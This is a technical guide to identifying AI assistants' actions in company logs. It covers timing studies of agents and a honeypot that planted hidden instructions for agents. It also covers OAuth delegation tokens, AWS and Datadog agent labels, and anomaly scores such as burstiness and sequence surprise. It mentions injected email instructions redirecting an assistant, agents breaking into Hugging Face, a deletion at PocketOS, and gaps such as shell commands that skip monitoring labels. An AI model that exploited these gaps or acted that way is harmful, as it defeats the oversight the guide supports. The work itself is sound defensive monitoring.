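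Listing and searching show unfamiliarity with the system, so an intruder who has just taken over the account, or a new employee, may leave a trace very similar to the assistant's. Companies can reduce this listing and searching by describing their systems in the assistant's standing instructions. Any broad listing that remains then deserves more attention.

When a search fails, as in the example, the model usually sends a corrected request as soon as it receives the error message. A person would have to read the message, perhaps look up the right word and type the search again. Netwrix's *System logs* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells software for monitoring system changes, warns that these quick corrections can look like brute-forcing, in which an attacker tries many inputs until one works.

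The number of attempts might help to separate the two, because an assistant that reads the error message often needs only one or two corrections. But Netwrix rightly points out that ordinary attack tools also retry fast and vary their input, as sqlmap does when it tests databases for SQL injection. The post contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how often a quick correction would mislead a monitoring team.

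In browser experiments for *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) noticed that Skyvern, an open-source browsing agent, repeatedly typed text into a web form field, deleted all of it and typed text with the same meaning. They suggest that the agent may have been trying out several versions from the model. People usually delete text to fix a typing mistake or change their wording. In this study they pressed the delete keys about as often as Skyvern did, so counting deletions wouldn't have distinguished them from the agent.

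Many assistants can also write a short program and run it. Suppose the clerk asks which of the company's 400 customers have no tax number on file. The model could look up each customer itself, or it could write ten lines of code to do so. Running the code counts as one tool call, but the accounting system receives 400 requests. The model is idle while the program runs, so the log shows 400 almost identical reads at even intervals, without the pauses an analyst might be looking for. If the system accepts bulk queries, the same job could leave a single entry.

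The number of operations is therefore a poor measure of what the assistant has done. The 400 reads look like any scheduled batch job, and the single query looks like a manager's monthly report. The log entries just before them may be more informative. An assistant will often have listed the fields in a customer record and tried the lookup on one or two customers first, whereas a scheduled job runs the same way every night without these exploratory steps.

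### Nights and weekends

Long gaps in a person's activity come partly from sleep, which an assistant doesn't need. If the clerk starts a large job at six in the evening, the assistant can continue past midnight under her name. An agent that runs without a user present may follow no daily pattern. According to Netwrix, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 carried out thousands of actions over a weekend.

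Activity at 3 a.m. is still weak evidence of an assistant, because a colleague in another time zone may be using a shared account, or the company's backup program may be running. An assistant can just as easily be mistaken for a person. If it acts only when the clerk asks for something, it will follow her working hours and stop when she has lunch. Its sessions over a week will then have the same long gaps as hers, and the two will differ only within each session.

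Even there, requests for approval can introduce gaps while the assistant waits for a person. If it asks permission to send the reminders at 17:58 and the clerk has gone home, the log may show nothing until 08:40 the next morning, then 14 emails in a few seconds. A baseline that averages the gaps across the whole session would mix the wait for the clerk with the assistant's computing time, so the longest and shortest gaps need separate treatment.

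### What the honeypot measured

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) contains some of the earliest timings of agents that type commands to a server. Reworr and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, ran a deliberately vulnerable server, called a honeypot, to attract attackers and study them. Before opening it to the internet, they tested it with their own hacking agents, built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Over 173 responses, the agents took a mean of 1.20 seconds and a median of 1.06 seconds to respond. Reworr and Volkov used 1.7 seconds as the rough upper limit for an agent's response time.

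Ordinary bots were even faster than the agents, averaging 0.67 seconds across 13,638 responses on the public internet. A rule that flags every response under 1.7 seconds would have caught a huge number of simple scripts along with the agents. To tell the two apart, Reworr and Volkov hid instructions in the server's messages that a language model might follow but a script would ignore. The honeypot recorded more than 8.1 million interaction attempts over about three months, and only eight looked like possible AI agents.

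Timing was meant to distinguish agents from people, who might also read the hidden instructions and follow them. The evidence for this is thinner, because Reworr and Volkov state that people need several seconds to read and reply but give no timings for a known group of people. Their closest example is one attacker who followed the hidden instructions with an average gap of 5.9 seconds and a median of 4.3. They think this was probably a person, but say it could have been a slow agent. Their guess is reasonable, but nobody knows whether it is right.

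The exact threshold of 1.7 seconds is now mostly of historical interest, because a newer model that reasons at length before each command could easily take longer, and a faster one could be as fast as the bots. Whatever the threshold, a company's logs already contain plenty of machine activity from backups, scheduled reports and data synchronisation. If the monitoring team assumes that anything too fast for a person must be the assistant, it will mislabel all of this activity.

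### Assistants that use a browser

Some assistants operate a web page as a person would, instead of sending requests directly. They often take a screenshot, send it to the model and receive one click or a few keystrokes in return. These extra steps make them slower. Akamai, a company that sells bot detection, reported in 2026 that agents' browser sessions often had gaps of 2 to 3 seconds between mouse events. That is longer than the average response of the GPT-4o agents in the honeypot, and a person could click that fast.

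Akamai's detector treats mouse events somewhat like words in a sentence and learns what a short sequence of them usually means. An agent's sequence tends to be sparse, with the pointer appearing in one place, moving directly to a button and clicking. A person's pointer, according to Akamai, wanders and backtracks. The people the detector misclassified as agents tended to be visitors who opened a page, clicked one link and left.

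Akamai calls these people genuine edge cases and expects that adding the average and spread of the gaps would correct some of the errors. That could help with longer visits, but a visit with one click has hardly any gaps to average. Such visits may be common inside a company, where an employee might open the holiday calendar, check one date and close it, as directly as an agent would.

Wang and colleagues compared agents and people on the same tasks. They built a website for booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum, then ran seven browsing agents on it about 1,000 times each. They also recruited 56 undergraduates, who did each task three times on their own computers. Using only typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour, a classifier could tell agents from students, and one agent from another, almost perfectly.

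The way agents entered text varied between products, and even within one. Three agents pasted their text. Of those that typed, Manus left an average of 1.4 milliseconds between keys and Skyvern 9.5 milliseconds. The students typed much more slowly and far less regularly, and they often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. Claude's browser extension normally filled in a field without any keystrokes, but it typed when the prompt told it to.

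The software between the agent and the page can also distort the timing. The code of Browser Use, another open-source agent, sets a delay of 18 milliseconds between keys, but Wang and colleagues measured 5.3 milliseconds. They think the browser held some keystrokes back and then processed them in a burst. A monitoring team that searches the log for the delay specified in an assistant's settings may therefore not find it.

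In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also timed the requests that reached their website, which makes their data closer to what a server log contains. Six agents worked through the same seven pages, 30 times each, and the researchers collected sessions from people and conventional web crawlers for comparison. ChatGPT's agent sent short bursts of requests with long pauses, and seven of its runs took about 700 seconds. Claude was fast and consistent. Gemini, Google's agent, was slow but also consistent, so looking for "regular pauses" would have worked well for detecting Gemini but badly for ChatGPT.

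Kang and colleagues conclude that timing depends heavily on the design of the agent system and may drift with the task or website. They also found that four of the agents skipped the final exercise in all 30 runs. The researchers attribute this to these agents planning the whole list of pages before they started, which made them most likely to omit the last one. In an office, an agent given a job covering 14 customers might regularly stop after 13.

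Their classifier identified the six agents, the people and the crawlers with 100% accuracy when it combined request timing with technical details of the connection and behaviour on the page. Every run used the same instructions on the same website, so that score is probably the best case. After only three requests, the F1 score was a little over 60%.

Technical details can identify an assistant even without timing data. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up websites with various defences against bots and sent six web agents to them. The researchers could distinguish all six from people and from one another by traits of individual requests, such as how the browser opened an encrypted connection and what information it gave about itself. Attempts to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect, because the disguise was unusual.

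A company can use these findings only if it collects the data they depend on. It could add a script to its own web applications to record typing and mouse movements, though the script would record its employees too. A web server can log some of the connection details. An outside service such as a hosted mail system may provide only the account, the operation and the time. The near-perfect scores from browser experiments are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on most corporate logs.

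### Why the pattern is more useful than the speed

The same assistant can be fast or slow depending on how it connects to the system. The invented Harlow job took 21 seconds with direct requests. It would take about 90 seconds in a browser if each of the 12 operations needed three mouse actions, with 2.5 seconds between actions. A program written by the assistant might finish the lookups in less than a second. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents typically finished a task within three minutes, but Skyvern sometimes took ten minutes to book a flight. A fixed limit on operations per minute would miss slow assistants and flag ordinary scripts.

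When an assistant's speed changes, the order of its operations is a more reliable sign than their timing. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by adding random delays between an agent's actions. Their classifier became much worse at identifying the model, but it largely recovered once they retrained it on sessions with delays. It then relied more on what the agent did, such as where it clicked and how often it followed links. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026), which tries to link attacks carried out through different AI agents, found much the same in a setting closer to a corporate log. The order of tool calls and the style of the prompts contributed most to its strongest score, and timing was a secondary clue.

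For the Harlow job, the useful pattern would be a broad listing, a failed search, a corrected search and then the same two lookups for each invoice. This pattern would look much the same if every pause were ten times as long. An anomaly score can use it only if the log preserves the order of the requests and includes the failed ones. If a company recorded only successful operations, its log would not show that the search had been corrected, which is one of the more distinctive parts of the sequence.

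A baseline learned from one coding assistant may be useless for the next one the company buys. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their classifier with one application and tested it with another, its performance fell almost to chance, although training on both restored most of it. The classifier also did worse on short sessions. Its F1 score, averaged over the four sets of tasks, was only 0.27 after ten actions and reached 0.72 after 100. These figures are only a rough guide, because telling 14 models apart is harder than telling an assistant from a person, but the 12 operations in the example are still weak evidence.

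People and assistants can also take turns within a session. The clerk may let the assistant find the invoices, open two of them herself and then ask it to write the draft. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* reports that behaviour on the websites the company protects often shifts from human to agentic and back during one visit. The finding relies on Cloudflare's own detector, so some of the shifts could be errors. But such shifts are to be expected when an assistant works beside its user, and an average over the whole session would not describe the behaviour of either the user or the assistant.

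## Recording whether a person or an assistant acted

If the log doesn't show whether a person or an assistant made each request, a monitoring team has to guess from behaviour such as pauses and failed searches. A company that can record this directly should do so before building anything that infers it. With 10,000 sessions a day, a classifier that correctly attributes 99% of them would still get 100 wrong every day, and nobody would know which ones. It might also do far worse once the company changed the application around the model, as happened in the experiment by Lugoloobi and colleagues.

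Even to infer who acted, the team needs reliable records of which sessions were the clerk's and which were her assistant's. It uses those sessions to build a separate baseline for each and to measure how often its detector is wrong.

Only cooperative software labels itself. An intruder with a stolen password won't label the session, and an agent label doesn't show whether instructions injected through an email changed the assistant's task. The company therefore still needs anomaly scores, but labels make the unlabelled entries in the log easier to interpret. If every approved assistant leaves a label, a fast, exploratory session without one probably belongs to an unapproved assistant, a script or an intruder.

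The company first lists the assistants in use and chooses how each one will identify itself. It then passes that identity through to the logs and checks that it appears there.

### Listing the assistants

In November 2025 Microsoft wrote that it had learned, after releasing a preview of its identity system for agents, that few organisations knew how many agents they had. Microsoft sells a product that addresses this problem, but the claim is plausible because an employee can install a coding assistant in a few minutes.

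The login service is a good place to start because it lists the applications to which employees have granted OAuth access. On developers' laptops, a settings file usually lists the MCP servers (the programs that connect an assistant to tools and data) and the credentials they use. A network gateway can show which AI services employees contact. For cloud accounts, AWS suggests tagging every role meant for agents, for example with "Usage: Agent", so that one search finds them all. All of these methods can miss browser-based assistants, so the company also has to ask its staff which ones they use.

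For each assistant, the list should give its owner, where it runs, its credentials, the systems it can reach and how its entries should look in each log. For example, the clerk's invoice assistant might appear under both its own name and hers in the accounting system, but only under hers in the mail server. The team then knows in advance that it can't tell from the mail log which of them acted.

Booth and colleagues ask whether the details that identify an agent should be fixed or change with the task. Monitoring needs both a fixed name, so the team can build a baseline, and a separate identifier for each session, so it can tell simultaneous jobs apart. The identifying details should also include the model's version, since a new model can change the assistant's timing.

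### Three ways to identify an assistant

An assistant can use the employee's own token, a delegated token that identifies both of them, or an account of its own.

| | The user's own token | A delegated token with both identities | A separate account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the log | The clerk | The clerk and the assistant, if the system records both | The assistant |
| For | Needs no set-up and works wherever the clerk can log in | Shows who asked and who acted; can carry fewer rights than the clerk has | Gives a clean baseline; works with no user present |
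| Against | Nobody can tell the two apart; cancelling the token may also log the clerk out | The login service and every receiving system must support it | The log may not show who asked; the account may have rights that the user lacks |

NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* calls credential sharing a bad idea in every context because it leaves nobody clearly accountable. The post makes the same criticism of assistants that run on a laptop under an employee's account, since they can impersonate her and use all her access.

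A separate account solves that problem but can give employees access to records they aren't allowed to see. Suppose ten clerks share one invoice assistant, and its account can open all of their customers' records. A clerk could ask it about a customer whose records are off limits to her, and the accounting system would allow the request. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with an employee making the request instead of an attacker.

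For work that an employee requests, the delegated token is usually the best choice. The assistant needs its own identity for this but no rights of its own, because it uses the employee's rights for each job. A separate account with its own rights makes more sense for an agent that runs overnight with no user. A company should use the user's own token only for systems that accept nothing else, and should then keep the assistant's transcript, which may be the only record of what the assistant did.

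### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the difference between sharing an identity and delegating rights. It is a technical standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

Under impersonation, the assistant gets a token that identifies only the clerk, so the accounting system can't tell the assistant from her. The token may still be short-lived or cover only some of her rights. Under delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity, and the token shows that the assistant is acting for her.

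To get a delegated token, the assistant's application sends the login service two tokens, a "subject token" for the clerk and an "actor token" for the assistant. The login service checks both. The clerk's token may contain a field called "may_act", which identifies a party that is allowed to act for her. If the login service approves the request, it issues a new token for the accounting system. The contents might look like this:

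```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "exp": 1790849220,
  "sub": "clerk",
  "scope": "invoices.read payments.read",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" }
}
```

The first two fields give the service that issued the token and the system that should accept it. The expiry time, 10:07 UTC on 1 October 2026, is written as seconds since 1970. The "sub" (subject) field identifies the clerk, and "scope" lists what the token permits. The "act" (actor) field identifies the assistant. Without "act", this would be an impersonation token, and the request would look like the clerk's own.

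If the application sends only the clerk's token, the result can't be delegation. Even if it also sends the assistant's token, the login service determines whether the new token includes both identities. A supplier's claim to "support RFC 8693" therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can identify the assistant.

The "act" field also doesn't show what kind of actor is involved. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the actor is an administrator, presumably a person. The monitoring software has to look up "invoice-assistant" in the company's list to identify it as an AI assistant. Tokens can also contain a "client_id" field, which identifies the application that requested them. If a system logs this field, the company may already have a workable label, as long as people don't use the same application by hand.

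If the invoice assistant passes part of its job to a second agent, the new token can contain one "act" field inside another, with the current actor in the outer field and earlier actors inside it. A system must ignore the earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request. They are included only for information, which would be useful to an investigator.

The accounting system still has to write these fields to its log. RFC 8693 covers token exchange and leaves logging to each system, so the accounting system could check the token correctly and then record only "clerk". The login service's log might show that the assistant obtained a token for the clerk at 10:02. That narrows the possibilities, but if she was working at the same time, it doesn't prove which of the later operations were the assistant's.

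### Standards work in 2026

RFC 8693 is a general standard for software that acts on someone's behalf. According to the trade publication Forkast, no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026.

Two proposals at the IETF would fill gaps in RFC 8693. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing standards offer no consistent way to represent a delegated actor in different kinds of token, or to classify its type. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, deal with jobs that pass through several services. RFC 8693 allows nested actors but gives no common rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors from one exchange to the next. Prasad and colleagues propose six sets of rules, which differ in how much of the chain each service can see and whether it can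 verify what it sees.

Both are individual drafts, which anyone may submit and which lapse after about six months unless renewed. McGuinness's April draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026. Building a logging system around either would be unwise for now, but both are useful as lists of questions to ask suppliers.

NIST is working on guidance rather than a new protocol. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference session announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). On 27 October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity separate from the people it works for, and an investigator should be able to trace the agent to whoever launched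 it. The agent's actions should go into a tamper-evident record that it can't alter.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't meet every tenet. It plans a practice guide with working examples, but NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has not yet published a project description. Searching for "SI agent" as well as "AI agent" will help readers follow this work because, according to Biometric Update, a September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence".

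A stolen token can also make the log misidentify who acted. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, so a thief who steals the assistant's delegated token will appear in the log as the assistant acting for the clerk. NIST recommends short-lived tokens that each work with only one system. It also points to DPoP, a method that makes the sender prove it holds a secret key as well as the token. In September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

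### AWS: labels added on the way

AWS labels requests that pass through the MCP servers it runs for customers. Each of these servers adds two "context keys" to a request before forwarding it to, say, Amazon's file storage. Context keys are values that AWS's permission system can test. AWS describes them as follows:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is "true" if the request came through any of these servers.
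- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of the server, such as `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com` for the one that manages clusters of applications in Amazon's EKS service.

The company can then set different rules for the same employee's credentials, depending on how a request arrives. This policy, adapted from an AWS example, prevents anyone from deleting stored invoices through a managed MCP server:

```json
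{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "KeepInvoicesSafeFromAssistants",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "s3:DeleteObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::customer-invoices/*",
    "Condition": {
      "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
    }
  }]
}
```

When an employee deletes an invoice directly, the request doesn't have the key, so the ban doesn't apply. But a missing key can also cause a policy to block employees by mistake. One AWS post gives a policy meant to make agents manage EKS only through the EKS server. It denies any request whose server name is not equal to that server's. An employee's direct request has no server name, and AWS's permission system counts a missing value as "not equal", so the policy would deny it too. Another AWS post fixes this by adding a condition that limits the denial to requests that came through a managed MCP server.

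In CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, the server's name appears in the "invokedBy" field and replaces the source address and the description of the requesting software. Software that detects stolen accounts often relies on the source address, so it has less evidence to work with when requests are labelled this way. The MCP server's own log entry for the tool call can supply the missing address, which is a good reason to keep both logs.

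AWS adds the keys itself, so a caller can't forge them. The keys show which route a request took, but they don't prove that a model chose the operation, because anyone with the employee's credentials could send a request through the managed server and AWS would add the same keys. They also don't identify the assistant, since two different coding assistants may use the same server.

Companies that run their own MCP servers have to add labels themselves. In the method AWS describes, the server takes on a temporary role and attaches tags such as "AccessType: AI". This is more flexible but easier to get wrong, and the company has to trust that nobody has altered the server's code. The tags appear in the log entry for taking on the role, and an investigator has to match the session name to connect later operations to them. The sample code from AWS gives every session the same name and has no tag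 for the employee, so a company that copied it unchanged could struggle to tell who had asked for what. It would be better to give each session a unique name and add a tag with the employee's identifier.

### Microsoft and Datadog: identities for agents

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents identities in the same system that holds employees' accounts. The November 2025 preview includes a registry of agents, built-in identities for new agents, access that expires after a set time, and ways to detect and block risky agents. It also covers the people who create and manage agents, so an agent should still have an owner after an employee leaves.

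Microsoft's registry can only include agents that someone has registered or that Microsoft's tools have found, so it may not be the "complete inventory" of a company's agents that Microsoft promises. Other suppliers can connect their agents, but an employee who pastes her password into an unknown assistant bypasses the registry. The registry's main advantage for monitoring is that a registered agent can have one stable identity across many Microsoft products.

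When one of Datadog's own agents acts for an employee, Datadog's audit trail lists the agent in the user field and the employee in a "delegator" field. Another field records whether a person was present and approved the action ("interactive") or the agent responded to a system event by itself ("autonomous"). Actions taken through Datadog's MCP server carry a separate marker.

This layout keeps the two identities apart, but it can mislead an analyst who doesn't know about it. A search for the clerk's user ID finds only what she did directly, so Datadog advises searching for her ID in either field to find everything. A baseline of her activity can also mislead. If Datadog starts labelling a type of action that previously appeared under her name, her activity may seem to drop suddenly.

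Even for its own agents, Datadog labels only some actions. It labels those taken from the full page of its chat assistant but not yet those from the small chat panel that opens beside other pages. It also does not yet label actions by agents that customers create with its Agent Builder. The actions resulting from the same request to the same assistant could therefore be labelled or not, depending on where the employee made the request.

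### Where labels go missing

Coding assistants can often run commands in a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. AWS warns that these commands go straight to its services with the developer's credentials, without passing through an MCP server. They therefore carry no context key or session tag, and the policy that protects the invoices would not apply. The deletion at PocketOS would probably have gone unlabelled too if labels had been added only on the assistant's usual route.

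A dedicated role for the assistant helps, because the role's name then appears in the log. But the developer has to select it, and a shell command may still use other credentials on the laptop. Running the assistant in a container (a closed-off environment on the same machine) that holds only the assistant's own credentials is more reliable. Its requests should then carry its identity whether it uses an MCP server or the shell.

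Labelled requests may be missing from a log because of its settings. AWS counts requests through its managed MCP servers as data events, so if a company has never turned on data event logging, its log contains few or no labelled requests and looks the same as the log of a company with no assistants. Other providers also leave some types of log off by default or sell them separately, so the team should check the settings for each system on its list.

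Identity can also disappear from the logs when one service calls another. If the assistant asks a reporting service for a list of overdue customers, and that service reads the customer database under its own role, the database log records only the reporting service. RFC 8693 provides a way to pass along both the user's and the assistant's identities, but every service in the chain has to use it, and Prasad and colleagues wrote their draft because there are no common rules for doing so. Without such rules, the company needs a request identifier that each service copies into its own log.

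Because of these gaps, a missing label doesn't mean that a person acted. Monitoring software should record "assistant" or "unlabelled", and never default to "person". Otherwise each unlabelled assistant session would become part of the employee's baseline, and the software would gradually learn to treat machine-like activity as normal for her.

### Checking that the label arrives

A simple test finds most of these problems. A tester creates a dummy file, opens it herself, and then has the assistant open it by every available route, leaving a few minutes between attempts and noting the times. For files in Amazon's storage, she should find the following.

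| How the file was opened | What should be in the log |
|---|---|
| By the tester, directly | Her role or account, with no label |
| Through an MCP server that AWS runs | Her role, with the server's name in "invokedBy" |
| Through the company's own MCP server | A session name that leads back to the tags |
| With a shell command from the assistant | The assistant's role if it has one; otherwise the entry matches her own |
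| Through a second service | That service's role, ideally with an identifier for the original request |

If the shell command leaves the same log entry as the tester's own action, the team has found a gap before an investigation depends on the log. The tester should also try an operation the system will refuse, to check that the log includes failed requests.

Whoever checks that the logs identify the assistant needs to look in the tool analysts search, as well as in the original log. Companies usually copy logs into a central system, and the copying software may drop fields it doesn't recognise. If an "act" field reaches CloudTrail or the accounting log but not the central system, analysts won't see it there when they investigate an alert.

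Two details of AWS's logs can make a successful test look like a failure. AWS notes that tool names in CloudTrail lack the prefix that the assistant's application displays, so a search for the full name finds nothing. Entries in CloudTrail's files also aren't in any particular order, so software that analyses sequences of operations has to sort them by time first.

The team should repeat the test whenever a supplier updates the assistant or changes its logging. Between tests, the team can count labelled operations each day. If the count for a busy assistant drops to zero, it is at least as likely that the labelling has failed as that the assistant has stopped being used.

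### Which log answers which question

An investigator usually starts with the data and works backwards. If a customer file has left the company, the storage log shows when each read happened and which role made it. The MCP server's log may then contain the matching tool call. In the format that AWS documents, that entry has the exact parameters and an identifier for the MCP session, and it can include the result. The company should restrict who can read the MCP server's log because it may contain customer data.

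When an assistant signs in to AWS's MCP server through OAuth, CloudTrail also records the sign-in, including an identifier for the application. Later requests include a reference to that sign-in session, so the investigator can connect a file read to a particular application even though the context keys identify only the server. If the login service replaces names with pseudonyms, as RFC 8693 allows for privacy, only that service's records can connect the session to the clerk.

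| Question | Where to look first | What to look for | Common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The login service's log | The "sub" field of a delegated token; in Datadog, the delegator's ID | A team shares one role, or the assistant uses its own account |
| Which assistant? | The login service's log, checked against the company's list | The "act" field, or the identifier of the application that requested the token | The assistant uses the employee's own token |
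| Which tool? | The log of the MCP server or of the assistant's application | The tool's name, its parameters and the session identifier | The assistant used a shell command, so only its transcript shows the call |
| Which data? | The log of the system that holds the data | The operation, the file or record, and the time | The company hasn't turned on logging of reads |

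## Turning a log into an anomaly score

Monitoring software computes an anomaly score by grouping log entries into sessions, reducing each session to a few numbers, comparing them with a baseline and combining the differences. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on analysing logs with language models, finds much the same procedure across the studies it covers. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to decide where a session ends and whose past behaviour to use as the baseline.

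### Grouping entries into sessions

The most reliable way to group entries into sessions is by an identifier for the login or token, if the system writes one into every entry. If the clerk and her assistant hold different tokens, their entries stay separate even when both work at once. If the log has only the account name, the software has to infer sessions from timing, for example by starting a new one after 30 minutes without activity.

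Guessing where a session starts and ends can merge two sessions or split one. If the clerk works by hand while her assistant runs, the merged session has timing that matches neither of them. If the assistant waits overnight for permission to send 14 reminders, the emails are put in a separate session from the searches that would explain them. An identifier from the MCP server or the assistant's application can link the two parts.

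Some tokens last for weeks, so one session might contain hundreds of tasks. The software can split such a session into windows of, say, 50 operations. The windows should overlap so that a short sequence crossing the boundary of one window still appears whole in another.

Before computing anything, the software also has to convert the entries to one time zone, sort them by time and remove duplicates. If the MCP server and the storage system both log the same file read, counting both entries would double the assistant's apparent speed.

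### Six features

A feature is a number that describes one aspect of a session. The table shows six features for each of the two invented logs of the Harlow job, in which the clerk and the assistant each carried out 12 operations.

| Feature | How to compute it | Clerk | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per minute | Number of operations divided by the minutes from first to last | 0.56 | 35 |
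| Median gap | The middle value when the times between successive operations are in order of size | 39 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Overlapping requests | The most requests in progress at any moment | 1 | 3 |
| Distinct resources | Number of different records, files or messages opened or created | 9 | 7 |
| Share of failed requests | Failed requests divided by all requests | 0% | 8% |
| Hour of day | The hour in which the session began | 09:00 | 10:00 |

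Operations per minute reveals bulk activity, such as copying the customer list one record at a time. But it is an average, so a long wait for approval can hide a burst. Recording the number of operations in the busiest minute as well helps reveal these bursts. That number was three in the clerk's log and 12 in the assistant's.

The median gap shows how quickly one operation usually follows another, and a single interruption hardly affects it. The clerk's 12-minute phone call pushed her mean gap up to 116 seconds, but her median was only 39 seconds. A very short median indicates software, though not necessarily an AI assistant.

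Overlapping requests also suggest software, since a person working by hand usually starts one thing at a time. Measuring overlap properly requires a start and finish time for each request. Many logs have only one time per entry, so the scoring software can instead count requests that begin within, say, 0.2 seconds of each other. The assistant's figure of three assumes that each read took longer than 0.1 seconds.

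A high number of distinct resources suggests that an account is reading far more widely than usual. The assistant's count is lower than the clerk's here because its searches aren't included, although each might have returned dozens of records. A more sensitive version counts only resources that the account hasn't used in the past 90 days. That would detect an assistant opening the payroll folder that its user has forgotten she can read.

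Failed requests are a sign of guessing, but the reason for the failure matters. "No such status" suggests that the sender doesn't know the system, while "access denied" means that they tried to exceed their rights. The software should count the two separately. It should also record the number of failures alongside the percentage, because this session's 8% failure rate came from a single failed request.

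The hour a session starts can be used to detect activity while the account's owner is normally asleep. Averaging past start times can mislead because hours wrap around at midnight, so the ordinary average of 23:00 and 01:00 is noon. The software should instead record what share of past sessions began in each hour, using the employee's own time zone.

### Burstiness

The median gap measures speed. Burstiness measures how uneven the gaps are, whatever the speed. As Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, define it,

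B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the mean of the gaps and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around the mean. B is −1 if all the gaps are equal and about 0 if events happen at random at a steady average rate. It approaches 1 when long silences separate tight clusters. Multiplying every gap by ten leaves B unchanged, so it adds something that the median can't provide.

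Here are two more invented sessions, with the gaps in seconds.

| | Person | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | 4, 11, 3, 95, 7, 22, 340, 6 | 0.2, 0.3, 2.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.9, 0.2, 2.4 |
| Median | 9 | 0.3 |
| Mean (μ) | 61 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 109.3 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.28 | −0.01 |

The person's session is burstier, as expected, since people pause to answer the phone and read the screen. But eight gaps are far too few to draw a conclusion. Without the two longest pauses, the person's B would drop to −0.16, below the assistant's. Even dividing by seven instead of eight when calculating the standard deviation, as many statistics programs do by default, moves the assistant's B from −0.01 to +0.02.

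Short sessions also limit how high B can go. By Kim and Jo's formula, B cannot exceed (√(n − 1) − 1) / (√(n − 1) + 1) for n gaps, which is about 0.45 when n is eight. They found the same limit in data from about 5.5 million Twitter accounts, where users with few tweets could never score as very bursty. A baseline that mixes long and short sessions would therefore make the short ones look more regular than they are.

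Their corrected measure removes the ceiling. With r for σ divided by μ, it is

A = (√(n + 1) · r − √(n − 1)) / ((√(n + 1) − 2) · r + √(n − 1))

This gives roughly 0.62 for the person and 0.08 for the assistant. The values are approximate because the formula treats the sequence as a loop, with as many gaps as events, whereas a session has one fewer gap than events. The correction also doesn't remove the random variation in which pauses fall in a session. A team can find a sensible minimum length by taking long sessions whose origin it knows, drawing samples of 10, 20 or 50 gaps from them and checking at what sample size B becomes stable.

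B also ignores the order of the gaps. The assistant's log has a long gap after every one or two short ones, and shuffling the gaps would destroy this pattern without changing B. The memory coefficient, the correlation between each gap and the next, can capture the pattern. It is about −0.55 for the assistant's session and −0.25 for the person's, but seven pairs of gaps are a weak basis for an estimate, just as eight gaps are for B.

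*Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, in which Goh and Barabási introduced both measures, reports that memory is weak in human activity. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024) adds that the memory coefficient is positive in many datasets but close to zero for some kinds of human activity. A strongly negative value over a long session would therefore be a reason to suspect software that alternates between sending and waiting. Neither work tested AI assistants, so a company would have to check this on its own logs.

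### How surprising is the order?

None of these features uses the content of the operation sequence, which is often more stable than its timing. A simple way to score the sequence is to ask how likely each operation was, given the one before it. The surprise of a session is the average of

−log₂ P(operation given the previous one)

where P is the probability in the baseline. The unit is the bit. An operation with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits and 1/1,024 gives 10, so each extra bit means the operation was half as likely.

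Suppose a session has the four steps below. The probabilities are invented. For the first step, the "previous operation" is the start of the session.

| Operation | Probability for the clerk | Bits | Probability for the assistant | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the types of record | 1/64 | 6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Searches customers | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Opens an invoice | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Opens the payments | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
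| Average | | 3.0 | | 1.25 |

The same four operations are quite surprising if the clerk performed them, but ordinary if her assistant did. Most of the difference comes from the first operation, listing the record types, which the clerk almost never does.

Now suppose the assistant exports the customer list in the last step instead of opening the payments. It has never done this before, so the export would have a probability of zero and infinite surprise. The usual remedy is to add one to the count of every possible operation. If the assistant's baseline contains 1,000 operations that followed an opened invoice, and the system has 24 kinds of operation, the export gets a probability of 1/1,024. The step then contributes 10 bits, and the session's average rises to 3.5.

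In a longer session, the average would hide a single unusual export. If the other 42 operations in a 43-operation session average 1.25 bits, one export at 10 bits raises the average only to about 1.45 bits. The software should therefore keep the largest surprise as well as the average.

Repetition can make an intrusion look normal. Once an account has opened one customer record, opening another is rarely surprising, so an intruder who copies 400 records in a row could get a very low average surprise score. Detecting this requires measuring operations per minute and the number of distinct resources accessed.

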